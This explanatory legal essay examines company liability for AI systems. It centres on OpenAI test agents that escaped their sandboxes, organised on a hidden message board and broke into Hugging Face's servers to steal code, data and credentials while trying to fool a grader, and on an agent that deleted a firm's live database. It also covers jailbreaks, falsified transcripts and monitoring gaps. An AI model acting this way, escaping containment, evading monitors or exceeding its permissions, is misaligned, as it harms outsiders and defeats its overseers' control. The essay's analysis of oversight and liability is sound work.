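# Corporate responsibility for AI systems that their developers cannot fully understand or control

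## What a developer may not know about its own system, and how the law holds a firm responsible

Corporate responsibility for AI systems covers how much care a firm must take to avoid harming people, who pays when harm occurs, what the firm must report, and who may switch the system off. Companies have answered in court for dangerous machines since the early railways. With AI, a company can build, sell and run a system even though its own engineers cannot say everything the system can do, or why it did a particular thing. Much of liability law depends on what a firm knew or should have known, so gaps in that knowledge can affect whether it is liable.

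### Learned behaviour

In ordinary software, a programmer specifies the response to each input. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, compares such software to a vending machine, which releases a drink when someone inserts a coin and presses a button. He contrasts this with a spam filter. Engineers supply emails, some marked as spam, and a learning program, rather than a person, works out the rules for sorting new ones.

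The large models behind chatbots are produced in the same way, on a far larger scale. Each is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and every connection between units has a numerical strength called a weight. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes the training. Examples pass through the network, and when the output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. After a vast number of adjustments, the result is a very long list of numbers. The engineers chose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but not the individual behaviours that resulted. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at the research group Redwood Research, says "you're sort of growing it."

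Engineers can inspect every one of those numbers, but they can't tell from the numbers alone what they mean. Interpretability, the research field that tries to work out the meanings, has produced tools that identify only some of what a model represents internally. Bengio and colleagues call the inner workings of models "poorly understood".

Developers learn what a model can do and how it behaves mainly by testing it. These tests, called evaluations, cover a tiny sample of the situations the model will encounter. The sample is even smaller for an AI agent, a model with tools such as a browser or a command line, because each step opens up new possible next steps. Test results may also mislead. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in use, and they report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI, one of the largest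 developers, acknowledged in July 2026 that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

### Explaining, predicting and stopping

The complaint that a developer "does not understand" or "cannot control" its system combines three different problems. Staff may be unable to explain the system's action afterwards, predict it beforehand, or stop it in time.

A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as giving instructions for a bomb. The developer's staff can read the whole exchange afterwards and still not know why it worked. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers did not understand why some jailbreaks succeed better than others, or why the training meant to prevent them is not more effective. Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that jailbreaks can be found only by trial.

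The case that prompted OpenAI's concession was a failure to predict. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which staff were using internally under monitoring. They gave it a public contest in training a small language model and told it to post its results only on the messaging service Slack. The contest's own instructions called for posting on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past the restrictions that should have kept it from reaching the site. Earlier models had stopped at that point, and none of OpenAI's existing evaluations had caught the behaviour.

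PocketOS is a small American company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. In April 2026, an AI agent working on a routine task there ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account Information Age reported, the agent found another credential with wider powers and deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds, too little time for a person watching a screen to stop it. The hosting company later recovered the data.

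In practice, a developer can have one of these shortfalls without the others. OpenAI's staff did not foresee the GitHub posting, but they could explain it well enough afterwards (the model had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one), and they could pause the model. Pausing it did not undo the effect, because other contestants had already seen the posting, and six later record entries cite it. At PocketOS, the deletion happened quickly because the hosting company's interface carried out the command without asking for confirmation. A conventional script with the same credential could have done as much damage.

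The PocketOS agent also produced what Crane called a confession, a list of the safety rules it had broken. This list may not explain the deletion, because a model asked to account for itself generates more text, and that text need not match the process that led to the action. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind say they are looking for such mismatches between a model's stated reasoning and its internal state. Axios quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on stress-testing models for hidden faults, as writing in September 2026 that this kind of auditing "is starting to get really hard".

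### How a company comes to be liable

An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it. A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a law firm's summary of a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, points out that a claim has to name a legal person, such as a developer, a deployer or a user. (The taskforce is a group of lawyers, backed by the Ministry of Justice, that sets out how English law applies to new technology.) A company acts only through its staff and its machines, and it can be liable in two main ways. Under vicarious liability, an employer answers for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job. A company can also breach a duty of its own, for instance by running its tests badly. It cannot hand certain duties to a contractor. An English employer, for example, must provide a safe system of work whoever supplies the equipment. Because software is not an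 employee, a claimant usually needs to find a human decision, such as releasing the model or giving it a powerful credential, and show that the decision was careless. Some philosophers doubt that there will always be such a decision to find, and call the result a responsibility gap.

The usual claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by carelessness. It has five elements, and *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example that helps explain them. A user tells a newly released model to make money, and the model hacks into strangers' bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this.

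The account holders must first show a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm them. American law starts from a general duty to everyone an activity foreseeably puts at risk of injury or property damage. English courts look more closely at the relationship between the parties, and whether a duty exists is harder to decide for firms further from the harm.

Breach means the defendant fell short of what a reasonable firm in its position would have done. Here the victims would point to tests the developer skipped or safeguards it left out. A failure to stop the system often falls under breach too, because a firm that knows its staff cannot react within nine seconds has reason to add a barrier that works without them.

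A claimant must also show that the breach caused the loss. Courts ordinarily ask whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. Slaughter and May, another law firm, note in their account of the English statement that an intervening act by someone else can break the chain of causation. If nobody can explain why the model turned to hacking, the victims will struggle to prove that more testing or different training would have prevented it. Many scholars conclude that AI upsets the law of causation. Herbosch disagrees, and compares the problem to medical malpractice, where it is often uncertain whether proper treatment would have saved the patient and courts have found ways to decide anyway. The comparison is a fair answer to the claim that the difficulty is new, but it offers claimants less help, because those in medical cases can at least draw on long experience of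 how patients fare with and without a treatment.

Foreseeability limits liability to the kinds of harm that a reasonable firm would have expected. Whether a harm qualifies depends largely on how it is described. A developer will say that it could not have foreseen this model breaking into these accounts by this method, while the victims will say that it could have foreseen an agent with internet access pursuing a goal by unlawful means. Developers' public statements about the limits of their testing support the victims' argument. In discussing criminals who misuse models, van der Merwe and colleagues similarly argue that a company that has acknowledged a danger will find it harder to call that danger unforeseeable. They also warn that foreseeability is "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and that judges sometimes use it to avoid a result they think unfair.

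The last element is damage, a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Physical injury and property damage are the clearest examples. A near miss gives nobody a claim in negligence.

### The Hand formula and the missing probability

How much care is reasonable? The best-known American answer comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, struck a tanker's propeller and went down with her cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody knew that she was leaking. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, held that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking. Hand put his reasoning into algebra. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability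 of the accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. The precaution is part of reasonable care when

B < P × L.

Suppose a $50,000 safeguard would entirely prevent an accident that would cost other people $10 million. A reasonable firm buys the safeguard if the accident has more than a 0.5 per cent chance of happening, which is $50,000 divided by $10 million.

Hand had no figure for P either, and offered the algebra only to bring the idea "into relief". But he did know that every vessel breaks from her moorings now and then, that storms and crowding make this likelier, and that wartime crews shifted barges in haste. For a new AI model, such background experience hardly exists, and testing supplies less of it than one might hope. If a model completes 1,000 independent trials without failure, the standard statistical bound (at 95 per cent confidence) still allows a true failure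 rate of about 0.3 per cent per task. Over a hundred tasks, that would mean a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure. The same result is also consistent with a chance near zero, so P could be above or below the 0.5 per cent threshold. This calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which the evaluation gap gives reason to doubt.

But an unknown P may still be large, and how much the ignorance matters depends on the burden, B. Requiring confirmation before an agent can delete a database is a very small burden, so Hand's test would require it on almost any estimate. Limited release under monitoring, with a way to pause, is also a fairly small burden, and it does not require anyone to predict the particular failure. The hard cases are burdensome precautions, such as holding back a finished model for months, because a firm and its critics can use different but defensible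 values of P and reach opposite conclusions.

Falling below industry practice is strong evidence of negligence, but matching it is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 1932 case in which operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, even though tugs commonly lacked one, because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost.

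### Other routes to responsibility

Under negligence law, a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing, even if its system did great harm. Under strict liability, the claimant must still prove harm and causation, but not carelessness. American courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, and have been slow to add to the list. Parts of product liability law are also strict. How far they apply to software is unsettled in much of the United States, and in England they generally cover AI only when it is part of a physical product. Where strict liability applies, the unknown probability of harm (P) is largely no longer an obstacle for the victim, because the firm pays whether or not it could have estimated the risk.

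In a contract, a supplier may agree in advance that its product will meet a standard, that it will cover a customer's losses, or that there is a cap on what it will pay. A&O Shearman report that the UK taskforce expects firms that do business with one another to divide liability for AI mainly by contract. A contract generally cannot take away the rights of someone who never signed it.

Regulatory duties come from statutes and the agencies that enforce them. They can require a firm to test a system or report an incident whether or not anyone has been hurt. The usual penalty is a fine paid to the state, which does not directly help a victim. Regulation and negligence law overlap, because American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence.

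Criminal law is for the most serious conduct, and the state prosecutes. For serious offences, the prosecutor must usually prove that some person intended the harm, knew of it or recklessly risked it. That is hard when an AI system selected the harmful act and no one at the company had thought of it.

### Who is who in the supply chain

When a model harms someone, several firms are usually involved. A developer trains the model or builds the system around it. If separate firms do those two jobs, the one that builds the system is the application builder. A deployer uses the finished system in its own business. Other companies supply training data or the computers everything runs on.

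All of these roles appear in the PocketOS case. Anthropic trained the model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere, the application builder, used it in a coding tool named Cursor. PocketOS was the deployer, and a company called Railway hosted its data. The car rental firms that lost their bookings had chosen only PocketOS. Crane blamed Anysphere and, more severely, Railway, while some of his critics blamed PocketOS for giving an agent so much access. Each firm controlled a different precaution, so the Hand formula could give a different result for each.

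A developer that runs an unreleased model on its own computers is also the model's deployer, and it has no customer to share the blame with. If the model harms an outsider, there may be no contract that settles who pays. OpenAI was in roughly this position in July 2026, when models under test broke into another company's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

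## OpenAI's test models and the intrusion at Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers store and share AI models and datasets. Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, copied private code and data, and collected passwords and keys to other parts of its business. Nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but they did not learn of the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face locked the agents out. Most of the dated record comes from a technical report that OpenAI published on August 26, so it is largely the company's own account of its mistakes.

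The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of characters, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the full extent of its models' abilities, so it switched off the filters that block hacking in its commercial products and relied on sandboxes to contain the agents. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but agents could fetch software from a shared internal store that could reach the internet. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers.

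### Warnings from May to early July

The trouble began during training on May 8, when OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through the software store and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and soon agents that should have been working alone were using the store as a message board. By May 26, some had reached the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access.

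On June 27 a security tool flagged unusual traffic inside the research network. The on-call staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other machines. They advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI does not explain why. The staff may not have known that agents had gained administrator control of the store the day before.

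Late on July 4 the agents' traffic crashed the store. The next day, responders investigating the crash found an unauthorised account and other signs that an intruder had administrator control. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they knew of and built a replacement. Replacing the store incidentally erased the message board. On July 6 they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the store's software. Tests resumed on July 7.

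OpenAI has since said that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered. By then people at the company had seen agents exchange messages, reach the internet and take over an internal service, but nobody in charge seems to have connected the three observations. The repair addressed the software that the agents had exploited, but not their tendency to look for a way out. The research model had done part of its training while the message board and the route to the internet were open.

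### The intrusion of July 11 to 13

Agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart, and by the end of July 8 they had a new message board. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. The agents had found a way to work out their flags without doing the tasks. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they looked for outside help instead of submitting them. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the flags would have passed. According to OpenAI, the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores.

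On July 10 an agent found exposed, working credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts on the internet and shared them on the board. By the afternoon of July 11, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's production servers, the machines behind its live service. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of those machines.

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own code in 41 server processes and took complete control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services. They copied a private 731-megabyte file of test material from one user's account and posted parts of other private data on public Hugging Face pages. One agent altered a private code repository, but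 the change never reached the live product. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

The incident also affected other companies and their customers. In a July 28 update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) listed four accounts that the agents had accessed on four other online services. The agents relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. They had also accessed a few more accounts during other tests. One of the victims was a customer of Modal, which rents out cloud computers. The agents took over the customer's rented machine and worked from it, but they did not compromise Modal's own platform. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

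No one at OpenAI knew about the intrusion, so no one there ended it on purpose. At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including every leading coordinator that outside investigators later identified. The investigators suspect that an external process killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

### From Hugging Face's disclosure to the last shutdown

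Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. The company had logged more than 17,000 events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire intrusion, but it could not tell whose model the system used. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its staff had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, which they ran on their own computers.

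OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents were still running, and between July 13 and July 19 they attacked OpenAI's own research network.

The alert that finally led to a shutdown came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when a monitoring tool detected unusual use of credentials. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of one of the machines that supported the research environment. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model, which had found and reused material that earlier agents left behind.

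On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while cleaning up after the intrusion. From this and other matches, the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

Shutting everything down took another nine days:

- On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all and cut the research environment's network access.
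- By July 23, staff reported that they had stopped all work on the family of research models involved, and they locked away the weights.
- On July 25, the company ended all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it.
- On July 29, staff found one more version from the same family and shut that down too.

The day before that last discovery, OpenAI had told the public that the research prototype was deactivated. That may have been true of the prototype, but the company evidently had no quick and reliable way to list every related model that was running.

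Outsiders wanted more detail throughout. Fortune (2026) reported that on July 23 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident. The company promised a technical report but gave no date. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. OpenAI published the full report five weeks after its first statement.

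### The METR and Redwood Research inquiry

An outside account appeared on the same day. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

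The board grew from a single request for help by an agent with an impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 per cent joined in. Many wrote in their reasoning (the text a model generates before it acts) that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found between three and six agents that briefly considered warning a human, but none that did so. OpenAI's own review found a few agents that refused to take part.

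OpenAI and METR give different accounts of the agents' motive. OpenAI's July statement said the models were intent on stealing the test's solutions, and its August report still gives cheating by finding solutions online as the main explanation. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason to investigate the grader.

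The inquiry had serious limits, which METR discloses. The team spent six days on site. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and added one of their seven questions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their text, although METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions except in cases it flags. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that wanting companies to remain willing to invite investigators affected some of its judgements in drafting and editing.

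Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were very long, so the investigators gave much of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found no case of them deliberately lying but is not confident it would have caught one. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of the record in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, though as far as METR could tell they did so only in small trials.

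The main counts are probably roughly right. OpenAI's first transcripts covered only about 30 per cent of the activity in the attack, but the company supplied a much fuller set after METR objected. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them. The figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it depends on how an AI model sorted the transcripts.

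The more important gap for judging the company is that the team did not examine the warnings in May, the safeguards, the handling of the incident or the planned remedies. So there is an outside check on what the agents did, but the public has little beyond OpenAI's word for what the staff knew and decided. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) that OpenAI's report contains none of its employees' reasoning. That leaves the advice of June 27 unexplained.

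### What the staff could not predict, stop or explain

OpenAI had trained some models to work together through an official tool, and it now thinks this training led them to work together in settings where it had not given them the tool. Nobody seems to have expected this in May. After late May, OpenAI can less easily claim to have been surprised, because some staff knew that agents were getting onto the internet against the rules, though perhaps they could not have predicted that Hugging Face would be the next victim. OpenAI's logs show agents using other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials on May 13 and May 26. The company has found no evidence that the May 26 activity led to the July attack, and it is unclear whether anyone noticed either episode at the time.

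Stopping the agents was technically possible for most of the period. Staff had taken the store offline on July 5, and they could have left ExploitGym off. Two weeks passed between the advice not to stop and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, whereas the damage at PocketOS took nine seconds. The failures were the decisions not to stop on June 27 and to restart on July 7. From July 8, staff did not know there was anything to stop. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, and it used them on many training runs, but it had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be generous, because the company improved its monitors after the incident with this behaviour in mind. Speed became a problem only on July 19, when the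 agents got further into OpenAI's network while people were still investigating the alert.

Hugging Face could not identify the model on July 16, and OpenAI needed several weeks to give a detailed account. Investigators could then reconstruct much of what happened from the agents' written reasoning and messages, though a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. Some things remain unexplained, including the mass stoppage of July 12 and why some agents thought that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to their test.

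### Ordinary containment failure or new danger

OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented" in July and a "warning shot" in August. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins described the July statement as "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A sceptic can use OpenAI's own report to argue that the incident came from ordinary security failures. The company ran a hacking test with the filters off, gave the agents a shared service that could reach the internet, left its best monitors off, and restarted two days after discovering a break-in. Security teams have long known to guard against each of these, whether the intruder is a person or a program.

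Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* objects to playing the event down, since this was the first publicly known case of an autonomous AI system designing and carrying out such an attack. Mowshowitz faults OpenAI itself for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. However, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that staff saw the incident first as a security problem and later as misalignment, meaning that the models pursued hard tasks by means their developer did not want.

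The evidence partly supports both explanations. In later experiments, OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in ChatGPT, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. This favours the containment explanation, because the company already had a measure that would probably have helped. But the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws, and few people designing a sandbox in early 2026 would have planned for hundreds of agents inside it to organise themselves.

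OpenAI has some interest in having the event seen as unprecedented, because that makes the harm sound hard to foresee, whereas ordinary care would have prevented an ordinary containment failure. "Unprecedented" seems fair for May. By July 7, "ordinary containment failure" fits better, since nobody needed to understand the agents fully to see a reason to keep one test switched off. Keeping it off would have been a small burden under the Hand formula, which is likely to matter for any legal claim over the intrusion.

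### The promised remedies and their delivery by December

OpenAI promised stronger isolation, wider monitoring, changes to training and a new procedure for incidents. The training changes would reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping, and teach it to distrust instructions from unknown agents.

The procedure is most directly relevant to the failures of June and July. Monitors are to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when the run continued unless somebody made a case for stopping it. The company also promised to decide which teams must be told about an incident and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It was working on a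 tool to find and halt tests across the company, and on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

Meanwhile, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it meant to release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It offered only initial guidelines, and the company was still working on a framework.

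By October 23, OpenAI was resuming frontier training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments, which the company attacked with its strongest models. The models found new ways out of the sandboxes and new paths to the internet. It is better that OpenAI found these weaknesses itself, but the result gives little reason to trust isolation alone.

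OpenAI seems to have released the promised shutdown tool on November 9. Its *Safety* news page lists a post from that day introducing Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, collects the current safeguards and includes a section on incident response and disclosure. Monitoring now covers all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, and that staff can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

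These reports all rely on OpenAI's own statements. If the figures are right, the company has largely fixed the delays in stopping a run that occurred from July 19 to 29. But the 35 seconds are counted only from when someone gives the order. On June 27, the on-call staff had already traced the activity to its source, and they let the run continue. The 30-minute rule now makes that decision harder to repeat, but it still depends on tired people at a busy company being willing to halt work that may turn out to be harmless.

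## Legal claims that OpenAI could face over the intrusion

Hugging Face has not sued OpenAI over the July intrusion, but two others have. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed in the same court on November 16. Hugging Face would receive no money from either suit. As of early December, no judge seems to have ruled in either case on whether OpenAI was careless or broke the laws against hacking.

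LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was taking no action, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Hugging Face may have good reasons not to sue. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, notes that Hugging Face's CEO said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and that OpenAI brought the company into its trusted access programme. Hugging Face was also exploring a sale at a valuation of $13 billion in August, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*, and a lawsuit might complicate that sale. It still has time to sue, since the federal hacking law, for example, gives victims two years to bring a civil claim.

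### Duty and foreseeability

Negligence best fits the facts, because the claimant does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the intrusion. California law would probably apply, since OpenAI is based there. A section of the state's Civil Code dating from 1872 makes people and companies liable for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. A company usually has no duty to protect strangers from someone else's wrongdoing, but OpenAI would struggle to rely on that rule because it built the agents and ran them on its own computers.

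In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a similar hypothetical case, in which researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm that escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. They thought it plausible that the company would be liable. The hypothetical differs from OpenAI's case because the researchers asked for a worm, while nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on Hugging Face. But in both cases, a company deliberately provokes dangerous behaviour and relies on a sandbox to contain it.

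Whether OpenAI should have foreseen the harm may depend on how broadly a court describes it. In *Cabral v. Ralphs Grocery* (2011), a truck driver had stopped beside a freeway for a snack, and a motorist who veered off the road hit the truck and died. In deciding whether the truck driver owed a duty of care, the California Supreme Court considered whether stopping there could lead to collisions in general, rather than whether he should have expected that particular one. A court taking the same approach would ask whether agents with hacking skills, no filters and a route to the internet might break into somebody's computers. Bonta argues in the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

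As evidence for this, Voss cites the paper that introduced ExploitGym, which OpenAI staff co-wrote and published in May. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, captured 210 flags, but 90 of them through a vulnerability other than the assigned one. A company that sees this in 43 per cent of a model's successes has reason to doubt that its models will keep to the task as set. However, exploiting a different vulnerability in a test target is very different from breaking into a company that nobody had mentioned.

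The warnings that OpenAI's staff had between late May and July 5 are stronger evidence against the company. OpenAI can answer that most of this activity happened on its own network, and that agents that misuse an internal tool will not necessarily attack outsiders. But *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST's complaint also lists a May attack on RubyGems, a public library of software packages, which came to light only after July. Even if OpenAI's staff did not know about that attack, a jury could ask whether a reasonable firm that found its agents on the internet in May would have checked where they had been.

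OpenAI's public reply to Bonta may not help it here. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That is a reasonable point about industry standards, but a danger that every major lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable.

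### Precautions and causation

OpenAI could have left ExploitGym off after July 5, switched on the monitors it was already using elsewhere, or given the agents a software store with no path to the internet. It could also have kept its hacking filters on, but that would have defeated the purpose of the test. Voss reports that several commentators have defended OpenAI by arguing that removing the brakes for a crash test does not make the crash a crime. The analogy fits the filters quite well but fits the July 7 restart less well, because a careful tester who had just seen a car leave the track would want to know why before sending out another.

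The Hand formula makes the disagreement clearer if P, the probability of harm, is split in two:

P = P(escape) × P(attack on an outsider, given an escape).

Suppose, using invented figures, that keeping the test off for a month would have cost OpenAI $1 million and that an attack would cost outsiders $10 million. Reasonable care would then require the pause if the chance of an attack exceeded 10 per cent. If staff on July 7 should have put the chance of another escape at 50 per cent, the risk would pass that threshold if the chance of an attack after an escape exceeded 20 per cent. OpenAI would probably argue that its repairs had made another escape unlikely and that nothing before July suggested an attack on another company. A claimant would answer that agents had already escaped more than once and that these agents had been assigned to hack. There is much less to argue about with the monitors,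 because OpenAI already had them and switching them on was a small burden.

Causation looks easier to prove than in many AI cases. Hugging Face would not need to explain why the models turned to hacking, because the agents would not have been running on July 11 if the test had stayed off. OpenAI could blame the people who left working credentials exposed on the internet, and flaws in how Hugging Face's servers processed datasets. This would more likely reduce the damages than defeat the claim, because California juries divide fault by percentage, as in *Cabral*, where the jury assigned 90 per cent to the motorist who died.

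### Purely financial loss

Hugging Face's biggest difficulty in a negligence claim may be the kind of loss it suffered. American courts generally refuse damages when carelessness costs a stranger money without injuring anyone or damaging the claimant's property. One reason for this economic loss rule is that the financial harm from a single careless act can keep spreading to more people. In 2015, a well at a gas storage site near Los Angeles began leaking and continued for about four months. Thousands of households moved out, and nearby businesses lost customers. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that those businesses could not recover lost earnings from the gas company.

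Voss records that Hugging Face rebuilt compromised machines, replaced passwords and keys, and hired outside forensic specialists. It is unclear whether the rule would bar a claim for those costs, because the agents did not physically break anything and courts have disagreed about whether interference with data is property damage. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that a former employee's mass emails to Intel's staff were not a trespass on its computers, because they had not damaged the computers or impaired how they worked. Hugging Face has a stronger case than Intel, since the agents took complete control of at least one machine. Copying code and data while leaving the originals unchanged is harder to call damage.

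California recognises an exception where the two sides have a "special relationship". In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant tenant could sue a contractor for profits lost through slow work, even though the contractor's agreement was with the landlord, because the work was partly for the restaurant's benefit. OpenAI did not run ExploitGym for Hugging Face's benefit, so the exception probably would not apply. Hugging Face could argue instead that it was the target of the attack, unlike the businesses near the gas leak, and that a court could compensate it without allowing claims from everyone the incident inconvenienced. The companies whose keys the agents took from Hugging Face would find this harder to argue, especially if they lost only the staff time needed to replace the keys.

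*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 article by van der Merwe and Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, proposes a change that would remove much of this difficulty. Courts would widen a developer's duty of care to cover economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. A human hacker who steals a company's data can owe the company compensation for financial loss, so on this view a developer whose carelessness lets a model do the same should also owe compensation. Hugging Face's situation would fit the proposal closely, but no court appears to have adopted it.

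### The proposed malfunction doctrine

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal test, the company might well have been liable without any argument about monitors. In an analogy Voss attributes to Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, a nightclub is liable for a bouncer who is too rough at the door, but not for one who leaves his post to assault a romantic rival. The agents were more like the rough bouncer, because they were pursuing OpenAI's goal by means it had forbidden. But a model is not an employee, so a claimant has to prove that OpenAI itself was careless.

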